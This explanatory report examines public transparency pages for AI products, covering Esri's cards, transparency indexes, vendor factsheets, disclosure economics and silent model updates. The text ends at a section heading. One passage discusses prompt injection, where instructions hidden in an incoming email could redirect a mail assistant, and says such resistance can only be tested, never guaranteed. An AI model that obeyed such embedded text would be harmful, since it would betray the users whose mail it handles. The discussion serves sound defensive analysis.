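# Transparency pages for deployed AI products: what they can disclose and what they cannot guarantee

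## What a transparency page is and what accountability requires

A transparency page is a public page where a company describes an AI product it runs: which model the product uses, where the computing takes place, what data the product can access and what the company has blocked it from doing. The readers are usually customers. An IT department may read the page before turning on an assistant, and the people whose mail or documents the assistant will process may read it too, though probably less often. These pages have no standard name. Esri, which makes mapping software, publishes "AI Transparency Cards". Red Hat, which sells business software, publishes an "AI system card" describing the components, data sources and intended scope of its customer chatbot, Ask Red Hat.

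Several older kinds of document serve related purposes. One is the model card, which describes a trained model on its own. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. It emphasised test results broken down by group, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women only after the systems were in use. But a developer can write a thorough model card without giving users any documentation of the finished product. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of Google, which attached a model card to its technical paper on PaLM 2, the model then behind the Bard chatbot, but had released no comparable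 document on Bard itself.

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and the data they use. Meta (2022) tried one on Instagram's feed ranking and acknowledged that such systems change constantly, so a card needs continual updating. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used the same term for a scorecard of audit results. AI developers now mostly use it for the long report that accompanies a new model and covers its safeguards and tests. An email assistant built on that model often comes from a different company, which adds its own instructions, data links and settings. The developer's report does not cover those.

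A privacy policy is a legal text on how a company collects and uses personal data, usually across all its products and often without naming a model. A security "trust centre" is a section of a company's website with its certificates, security practices and lists of subprocessors, the other companies that handle users' data on its behalf. Transparency pages often sit inside a trust centre and can be much more detailed than the general statements around them. Esri promises in its trust centre that prompts given to its assistants "will never be shared" unless the customer authorises otherwise. Its card for one of those assistants lists Microsoft as the subprocessor that runs the language model. The two statements may well be compatible, since privacy lawyers commonly treat a subprocessor as an extension of the provider, but a customer who read only the general promise would not learn that the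 prompts go to a Microsoft service.

### Esri's cards, field by field

Esri says in its *Transparency card structure* that it writes transparency cards because model cards document the model but not how Esri has built it into a product, what the feature is for or which safeguards surround it. The template, *AI Transparency Card Structure* (2025), has 34 fields. Esri marks eight of them as aligned with two existing model-card templates, from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

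Many fields have a fixed set of answers. Under "Management", which covers how a customer turns the feature on or off, the options are opt-in by an administrator, opt-in by installation, or no choice, which Esri calls rare. For stored prompts, card writers choose from "no", "not by default", "yes, required" and "yes, opt-out available", and must give a retention time and a purpose for any answer other than "no". They give the processing location separately for the product, the AI feature and the language model, since these can run in different places. "Deployment" distinguishes between online services, self-contained software that the customer installs, and installed software that calls an external service.

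Two Esri documents titled *AI Transparency Card* (July 2025) show the format in use. One covers the Survey123 web designer assistant, which drafts questionnaires, and the other covers the Business Analyst assistant, which suggests workflows and reports.

| Field | Survey123 web designer assistant | Business Analyst assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model used | GPT-4o, through Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 |
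| Where the language model runs | United States, Microsoft as subprocessor | United States, Esri's own infrastructure, no subprocessor |
| Prompts stored | Only when the user gives feedback; 30 days | Only when the user gives feedback; 2 years |
| Deployment | Online service | Online service |
| Switching on | Administrator opts in | Administrator opts in |
| Certification of the product | FedRAMP Moderate | In progress |
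| Certification of the AI feature | None | None |
| Encryption in transit | Partial | Partial |
| Adversarial testing | Ad hoc | Ad hoc |

Some of these entries are unflattering. Esri's *AI Transparency Card* (2025) for its translation assistants also discloses something that marketing copy would have left out, which is that the underlying Microsoft translator undergoes no explicit audit for societal bias. Showing the two certification rows together is also useful, because a customer who saw only that Survey123 holds a government certification could easily assume that it covered the AI inside.

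The cards also change over time. The February version of Esri's *ArcGIS AI Transparency Card* (2025) for the Business Analyst assistant listed the model as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, gave no country in the location field, and answered "Yes" on encryption in transit. By July, the card listed a different model, named a country, and gave the encryption answer as "Partially". Esri had also reworded the encryption question to ask about "end-to-end" encryption, a higher standard, so the answer may have changed even though the system did not. The July card has a new version number but no list of changes, so readers cannot tell whether the encryption itself changed.

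In June 2026, Esri's index, *Transparency cards*, had completed cards for only three of the ten assistants it listed. The other seven were marked as in process, although customers could already try at least some of them in beta.

### The example page

The following invented page describes an assistant that summarises mail, drafts replies and finds meeting times inside an office email program.

1. The assistant runs model X, snapshot of 1 September 2026.
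2. It runs in the EU data centres of one named cloud host.
3. It reads only the signed-in user's mailbox and calendar.
4. It keeps prompts for 30 days and does not train on them.
5. It has no permission to send email and no route to the open internet.
6. It does not act on instructions hidden in incoming emails.
7. Company staff cannot read conversations.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 have direct counterparts in Esri's format, and claim 6 would fit loosely under its fields for guardrails and adversarial testing. Claims 3, 5 and 7 have no dedicated field. Esri could put such facts in the free-text "Security Mechanisms" field, but a card can be complete without stating what the feature has permission to access, which network routes are open to it or which employees can read what users type.

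The product described in the seven sentences has several parts. The model is a very large file of numbers that a developer produces by training. Given a text, it computes a continuation, but on its own it cannot open a mailbox or send anything. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The company's software starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message (such as "never propose meetings before nine"). A connector, a link that lets the product read or change data in another service, fetches the messages. The software combines the instructions, the request and the messages into one text and passes it to the model, which runs on the machines of a host, the cloud company that supplies the computers. The model returns either a summary or a request for a further step, such as looking up a calendar entry, which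 the software carries out if its permissions allow. Some companies run such steps in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach.

The sequence explains why claims 5 and 6, which look alike on the page, depend on quite different things. Claim 5 describes an access limit, a restriction that works outside the model. If the email service has never granted permission to send, it rejects the request whatever the model produces. Claim 6 describes a behavioural limit. The text of an incoming email reaches the model in the same stream as the company's instructions, so the claim holds only if the model treats that text as material to summarise rather than as instructions to follow.

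A model name can refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or it can be an alias, which stays the same while the developer may replace the snapshot behind it. OpenAI's list of model names for programmers includes the alias "gpt-4o" and the snapshots "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". In its *Changelog* for 9 July 2026, OpenAI explains that the alias "gpt-5.6" routes requests to "gpt-5.6-sol". The name "GPT-4o" on Esri's Survey123 card therefore does not identify the snapshot, while "Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407" identifies one release. Claim 1 on the example page is informative mainly because it includes a date.

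Product names are even less specific. Esri's *Innovating GIS with AI Assistants*, a set of slides for customers, reports that an October 2025 update moved the company's documentation assistant from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The assistant kept its name. Esri announced the change, but if it had not publicly tied the change to a named version and date, customers would have had a silent update.

### What accountability requires

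Writers on algorithmic accountability often start from a definition from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens examined whether European Union institutions answered to anyone, and found "accountability" used so loosely that it could mean almost any kind of good conduct. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, or an individual such as a superior or a journalist.

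Bovens does not count informing the general public as giving an account, because the actor has to explain itself to a specific forum and feel obliged to do so. Transparency is a precondition for accountability because it may supply a forum with material, but it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum".

By this standard, the company behind the example page has met part of the first requirement by supplying information. It has justified little of what it discloses, such as why it chose 30 days rather than seven. It has addressed nobody in particular, and publishing the page gives no reader a right to a reply. The page itself also doesn't determine what happens to the company if claim 7 turns out to be false.

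Bovens allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a company that undertook to keep its page correct and to answer questions about it would come closer to his definition. Some scholars hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough for accountability, but Bovens also requires the possibility of sanctions, because without it he sees only a "non-committal provision of information". The page falls short on either view, since even the more lenient one requires debate.

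NSGIC's *AI in ArcGIS update QA* (2025), the record of a question session between Esri and an association of US state mapping officials, is a small example of a transparency page reaching a forum. Esri's representative explained that most of its assistants use OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft Azure, and pointed to the trust centre for details. Esri writes the cards for these assistants but neither develops the models nor runs the data centre. The association cannot fine Esri, but its members can leave the assistants switched off. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include this kind of informal pressure. The customers chose to question Esri, and the published cards gave them something to ask about.

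Later work on AI has adapted the scheme. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as present only when all five are. Bovens did not list standards separately, but they are a useful addition because the example page gives no standard for judging whether 30 days is a good retention period. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which also builds on Bovens, says that any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help someone give an account to a forum. A dated claim is such a record. If a customer discovers that employees have been reading conversations, claim 7 prevents the company from replying that it never said otherwise.

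*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), which draws on a municipality's assessment of an AI recruitment tool, argues that a system is transparent to a person in a given role to the extent that it can settle the questions that person legitimately has, and that disclosure not tied to such questions becomes tokenistic. The example page does reasonably well for an IT administrator, who wants to know about hosting and permissions. An employee may care more about whether her manager can see what she asks the assistant, and none of the seven claims covers that. Claim 7 concerns the staff of the company that makes the product, and her manager works for the customer. The paper adds that no presentation can help where the information does not exist. If the company keeps no log of which employees open conversations, it cannot say who read one last March, however well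 it writes the page.

### Disclosing, verifying, assuring and guaranteeing

Readers easily take a published claim for more than it is, so it helps to keep four verbs apart.

To disclose something is to state it publicly. In claim 1, the company discloses a model's name and date, so a reader learns what the company asserts. This has some value because anyone who later finds evidence of a different model can compare it with a specific statement.

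Verifying a claim means obtaining evidence for oneself. A customer's administrator can often verify part of claim 3 by checking the list of permissions that the email service has granted the assistant for access to other people's mailboxes. Esri's customers can check the "opt-in" on the card more easily. *AI Assistants in ArcGIS Provide Practical Help and Give Useful Results* (2026), an article in Esri's own magazine, ArcNews, explains where in the settings an administrator allows or disallows the assistants. Such checks cover only what the customer can see on the day the customer looks.

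Customers cannot see the evidence for claim 7, which consists of internal access rules and logs. An independent party can examine this evidence and report on it, which is called assurance. The value of that assurance depends on the scope of the examination as well as its quality. For example, Esri announced that a third party had audited the infrastructure of ArcGIS Online, its online mapping service, for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An infrastructure audit does not by itself provide assurance about a particular AI feature running on that infrastructure.

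A guaranteed claim cannot fail, at least under stated conditions. The company worded claim 6 as a guarantee covering every email that anyone might send to a user. Its evidence can only be a record of attacks that it tried and the model resisted, and the next attacker may write something new. An honest version would give the tests and the failure rate. Half of claim 5 can be read more strongly. If the email service refuses every request from the assistant to send mail, no output of the model will send mail through that account, provided the service enforces its permissions correctly and nobody changes them.

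## What companies publish, leave out and get wrong

Esri's cards record what one company decided to tell its customers. Three recent studies measure disclosure across many companies, although none covers transparency pages in the strict sense. One study covers model developers, and another covers AI agents, which are products that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The third is the closest to the example page and examines sheets that vendors fill in for American local governments.

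### What developers publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products such as the email assistant. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model (such as training data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases, and each company then had a chance to correct its record. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

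The average in 2024 had been 58. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October 2026 that still treats the 2025 edition as current, puts the drop in its headline and mentions well down the page that the criteria had changed. That caveat deserves more prominence, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older indicators. They deliberately made several harder to meet. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but the new rules require a list of the capabilities it specifically optimised late in training. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also states that the criteria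 are harder to meet and that the new average is still four points above that of 2023.

The companies and the method of collecting information also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports, but in 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The seven scored about twice as high as the other six. A company that writes its own report can reveal facts that no outsider would have found, and the correction round alone raised scores by almost ten points on average. So a low score may mean that a company is secretive, but it may also be partly due to the company not taking part.

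Comparing the same companies helps a little. Of the nine developers scored in both years, seven fell, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18). IBM rose from 64, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. But these nine also faced different questions in the two years. The firmest evidence of a decline is in the individual cases where a company used to answer a question and no longer does:

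- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.
- OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.
- Amazon promised in 2024 to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and to give them time to move. A year later, it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models.

These are real withdrawals, but they don't establish that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

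The Amazon case is directly relevant to claim 1 of the example page. All 13 developers publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, disclose no protocol for versioning and retiring models. A company that builds on a model from one of these six may have trouble telling its customers which version they are getting. Claim 4 has a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data after the user asks for deletion.

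Developers in the index disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could increase a company's legal exposure. Even the capability results are hard to check, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was trained on the questions.

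### What is public about agents

A developer's score covers its main model and may not apply to the product that customers use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms for automating office work. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each, from the developer's legal name to the product's emergency stop. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test how the agents behave.

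No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). In the safety fields, the share was 56% (135 of 240).

| Public information found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
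| Third-party testing | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study later in their paper counts only two. For most of the other agents, readers have only documents on the underlying model, although the researchers argue that much of an agent's risk comes from the tools, memory and policies around the model.

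An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so some of the 21 agents without documented sandboxing may well run in a sandbox. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Among the office platforms, which resemble the email assistant most closely, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for the chat applications. Companies often publish general security and compliance claims instead. HubSpot, the marketing-software company behind the agent builder Breeze, has a trust centre that lists certifications and compliance claims, including SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. HubSpot also discloses that an outside firm carried out penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but it gives neither the method nor the results.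 This is better than no disclosure, but a buyer cannot tell whether the testers tried the kind of attack in claim 6, where an incoming email carries hidden instructions.

The two indexes also rank companies differently. Business-focused developers took the top three places in Wan and colleagues' ranking, with IBM first. In the agent catalogue, however, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate is one of four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run. The two findings are compatible, because IBM earned its 95 points for what it publishes about its Granite model and the policies surrounding it. A customer who inferred from this score that IBM's agent product was equally well documented would be wrong on at least this point.

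### What vendors write for their buyers

The documents in the third study are the most similar to the example page because vendors wrote them about their own products for prospective buyers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, created an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable public registry. Vendors generally have to submit one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

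*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a published rubric for transparency in government AI. Vendors did best on the intended use and limits of their products, where 16 sheets got the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them.

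Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some of the others reported a figure that a buyer could hardly use, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None used a public dataset, so no agency could compare two products on the same material. Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. A busy department may want to know this, but it doesn't show how often the reports contain errors.

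The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw the registry as a place to advertise, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Some buyers encouraged this, such as a finance specialist in a small city who cared whether a product solved the problem but not how it worked. Vendors also worried that American public-records laws would let competitors obtain anything they wrote to an agency. Many could not have answered fully anyway, because they build on other companies' models and know little about how those models were trained.

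Kuehnert and colleagues do not accuse the vendors of bad faith. They studied only vendors who had already joined an effort to disclose, so the wider market may be worse. The coalition's own reviewers mostly check that a sheet is complete and leave each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. A vendor can therefore pass the review by writing something in every box, which probably explains much of what the study found.

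The sheets did help start conversations. One agency official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it didn't suspect a trap, and the two sides continued the discussion from there. In Bovens's terms, accountability begins this way, when a particular forum questions a particular company. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

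### Why silence persists

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies should not stay this silent for long. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each consider a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. Buyers can't see the quality, but they notice when the seller says nothing.

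Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across firms, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and proving quality costs nothing. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average, 50. A firm at 80 is then paid 30 less than its product is worth, so it discloses, and so does every other firm above 50. Once buyers realise that the silent firms all lie between 0 and 50, they expect only 25 from them, which gives every firm above 25 a reason to disclose. The expectation drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI products, companies would fill in their transparency pages without any law requiring it, because readers would assume the worst about whatever a company left out.

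If disclosure has a cost, the process stops partway, as Verrecchia showed for company accounts in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Let *c* be the cost and *t* the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Firms with quality between 0 and *t* stay silent, so buyers value them at the average, *t*/2. A firm at *t* gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*.

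If disclosure costs 20, firms worth less than 40 stay silent, and buyers value them at 20. A firm worth 50 discloses because it keeps 30 after that cost, more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. A firm worth 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent. If the cost rises to 50, the cut-off rises to 100 and all the firms stay silent.

Writing the page is a small part of the burden of disclosure for an AI company. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and developers facing copyright suits have an obvious reason not to list their training data. These risks also vary between firms. IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) were the only developers to say what their models cost to build. The developers thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it, and they may well have more to lose.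 But the risks can't fully explain the differences in disclosure, because IBM earned every point on training data and computing while Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how much each company cares about transparency.

Unravelling also requires sceptical buyers. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants guessed numbers that other participants could reveal or withhold. Their guesses about withheld numbers were too high, even though those numbers were usually low. Readers of a transparency page face a harder task because they first have to notice that something is missing. Someone who reads the seven claims on the example page may not think to ask whether her manager can see her requests.

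The seller may also not know the answer. Many FactSheet vendors could not describe the training data of a model they had licensed. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that the possibility of an uninformed seller can be enough to keep some informed sellers silent. When buyers know that some sellers have nothing to report, they can't treat every silence as bad news, so a seller with poor results can withhold them without giving itself away.

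The argument fails if buyers cannot check what sellers publish. If a firm that scores 10 can publish "90" as easily as a firm that scores 90, the number carries no information, and buyers go back to expecting 50 from everybody. Penalties for false statements can help only if someone is likely to discover the falsehood. An accuracy figure "based on internal testing" is close to impossible for buyers to check.

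A customer should therefore judge a missing claim by whether the company could have supported it. A company could support the first half of claim 5 by pointing administrators to the list of permissions, so if it doesn't say whether its assistant can send email, the customer has good reason to be suspicious. But any company can print claim 7, that its staff cannot read conversations, even if it's false, so a company that leaves it out may be more scrupulous than one that includes it.

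### How accurate self-written descriptions are

The three studies above counted what companies disclose but did not test whether the disclosures were true. The closest large body of evidence on accuracy comes from mobile apps. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label stating what data an app collects and why. Google introduced a similar "Data safety" section for Android apps in 2022. Developers write these descriptions themselves, but researchers can check them by running an app on a phone they control, recording the data it sends, and comparing that data with the label.

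*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest method, which was to open iPhone apps from the German App Store and record their traffic without interacting with them. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) operated the apps automatically and also tried to work out why each piece of data left the phone, which Apple's label must also state. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) did comparable work on Android.

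*See No Evil* (Mozilla, 2023), the best-known study of Google's labels, compared the labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and did not measure how the apps behaved.

| Study | Apps | Label compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 (Apple) | Traffic from an untouched app | At least 276 (16%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 (Apple) | Data sent while the app was in use | Nearly two-thirds left out data they sent |
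| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 (Android) | Data sent while the app was in use | 81% |
| Mozilla | 40 (Android) | The app's privacy policy | 31 (78%) |

The first figure is low partly because an app that nobody has interacted with has had little chance to collect anything. Mozilla's figure calls for more caution than the rest because when a label and a policy disagree, either could be wrong. Google also objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while the label covers one app. The three traffic studies do not have this problem. Their methods and samples differ, so the spread from 16% to 81% is not evidence of a trend, but all three found that false labels were common.

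Recorded traffic does not reveal what a developer intended, so the studies can't show how many of these errors were lies. There are good reasons to think that confusion played a large part. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers work on labels for their own apps and interviewed them. The developers misread Apple's definitions, were unsure what the third-party code in their apps collected, and both under-reported and over-reported data. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 1.1 million Android apps, also found both kinds of error. A dishonest developer has no motive to declare data that an app never collects, so over-reporting suggests misunderstanding, or perhaps excessive legal caution.

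Third-party code was also the most common source of the mismatches that Arkalakis and colleagues found. Developers often add ready-made components for advertising or usage statistics, and these send out data on their own. But in 41% of cases, the researchers traced a mismatch to the app's own core code, which its developer can more reasonably be expected to know.

Some labels mislead even when the developer has followed the rules. Google does not require developers to declare data as "shared" when they send it to a service provider that processes it on their behalf. Esri seems to use a similar definition when it promises never to share prompts.

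### How far the parallel with AI products holds

Honest errors about AI products also arise mainly because the company describing the product did not build all of it. Suppose the company behind the example page deletes its own copies of prompts after 30 days, as claim 4 promises, but an error-tracking service its engineers installed keeps some for 90. The claim is then false, and the person who wrote it may not have known. Updates add to the risk, because an engineer can add such a service in an afternoon and may not know that a public page exists.

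The comparison is weaker in other respects. App labels are compulsory, even for individual developers with no legal department. A firm selling an email assistant to other companies has lawyers, and its customers may have written its promises into a contract. It also chooses its own claims, so it can leave out whatever it is unsure of. These differences probably make careless errors rarer than in the app stores. But a firm that chooses its own wording can also make statements too vague to be wrong, and the FactSheets contain many of these. The error rates for apps therefore can't be used as either a high or a low estimate for AI products.

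The biggest difference is in what researchers can observe. In the app studies, they saw data leave a phone but could not see what happened to it on the company's servers. For an email assistant, nearly everything of interest happens on servers, from fetching the mail to deleting the prompts. A recording of the traffic from an employee's laptop would show requests going to the company and answers coming back, but not whether the company kept the prompts for 30 days or 300.

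## Checking which model is running, and where

Claims 1 and 2 of the example page are about which model the assistant uses and where it runs. Customers cannot inspect the servers, but they can learn a fair amount about the model by collecting enough of its answers. They have far less evidence of where it runs.

### What can change while the name stays the same

Suppose the assistant does run the 1 September snapshot of model X on the day the company publishes claim 1. Any later training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A developer that keeps each snapshot fixed will release the new weights under a new date, so a reader can see that the page is out of date. Changes to other parts of the product usually come without a new date.

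The host may store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization). This saves memory and money but slightly alters the answers, and a host could argue in good faith that it is still running the same snapshot. The email company may also rewrite the system prompt. If it adds an instruction to keep summaries under fifty words, the assistant may start to leave out a deadline mentioned at the bottom of a long message, even though the model hasn't changed. Most products also have filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Some have routing, software that decides which model handles each request. If a company sends simple requests to a cheaper model at busy times, claim 1 could be true of most requests but not all.

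Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, add several other layers, including the tools a model may use and the computing power it may use for an answer. They point out that governance rules attach mainly to the weights, although many changes happen outside them. Claim 1 has the same limitation, since a snapshot's date covers little beyond the weights.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to find out whether outsiders can follow a chain of custody from a safety evaluation to the system that users get. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock and Replicate, that run models from several developers. One person did the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access through the providers' APIs, which let other companies' software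 send requests to a model. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed.

| What the provider publishes or allows | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that leave outsiders free to benchmark | 3 |
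| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got 22, a slightly higher share of the points it could have earned than OpenAI's, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The contrast between the rows matters more than the ranking, because it shows that most providers test their models and publish figures but give readers no way to connect those figures to the product on sale.

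The zero in the last row needs careful reading because the paper applies two standards. The scoring notes require only that outsiders can match the model in the API to a particular published evaluation, which one sentence in a system card could make possible. The main text requires that they can confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the provider tested, which no document can show. Anthropic comes close to meeting the weaker standard. Its newer model names refer to fixed snapshots, and it states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not every number describes the model that customers use.

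Even when a company documents a lot, it can be unclear which documented model a customer is using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 runs to forty pages and gives safety scores for variants called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers who want a fixed version request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which variant that is. The date is that of the model's launch, so a reader can make a reasonable guess, but an auditor who has to sign a report needs more than a guess.

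DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months it documented ten releases under that name in its release notes. A product page that said "we use deepseek-chat" would have stayed true throughout, but its readers would have had to follow DeepSeek's notes to know which model was running. Eight of the nine providers have a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe changes in how an existing model behaves.

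A model's behavior can also depend on its host. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Together AI and Groq both run gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses. None of the other six hosts discloses this, although Together AI's example suggests that it would not be hard.

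Replicate goes furthest in tying each name to a specific version of a model. It labels each version with a content hash, a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Old versions stay available under their hashes. The hash prevents a host from quietly attaching an old label to a new file, at least if someone else has a copy to compare. But customers don't see which file the host's machines load, so Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far in concluding that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical model. Customers still have to trust the host about what it loads unless it also offers attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded.

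Terms of service may hinder outsiders who want to run their own tests. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be interpreted that way. Only Cohere's mention benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Because OpenAI is a direct rival, this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university, but a small research group may not want to pay for legal advice on whether its tests are allowed.

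### When a change should be disclosed

The EU AI Act and similar rules require companies to respond to "substantial" or "material" changes but rarely define them in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- A capability trigger applies if a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, markedly alters what the system refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous ability that it lacked before. The provider would have to repeat its full safety evaluation.
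- A drift trigger applies if the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift measurably under an unchanged name. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies if the provider modifies a part of the deployed system, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing. The provider would have to record the change in a log within a fixed period.

The component trigger would be the most useful one for users of the email assistant. Adding an instruction to keep summaries under fifty words would hardly change benchmark scores, but the log would include the instruction and the date it was added. A customer whose staff had begun to miss deadlines could find it there.

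Abraham and Bucknall concede that their thresholds are only illustrations and that somebody has to decide which behaviours matter. They also concede that providers could tune their systems to the fixed prompts and let them drift elsewhere, which rotating or secret prompts would reduce but not prevent, and that companies will dislike the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes, though they don't claim that the risks are equal. This reply works better for the log than for the thresholds, because a company can record that it changed a filter without anyone agreeing on what counts as dangerous. But a company that edits its prompt every week will produce a long list of trivial entries that few customers will read.

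The triggers would not change the contracts that discourage testing, so Abraham and Bucknall also want a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

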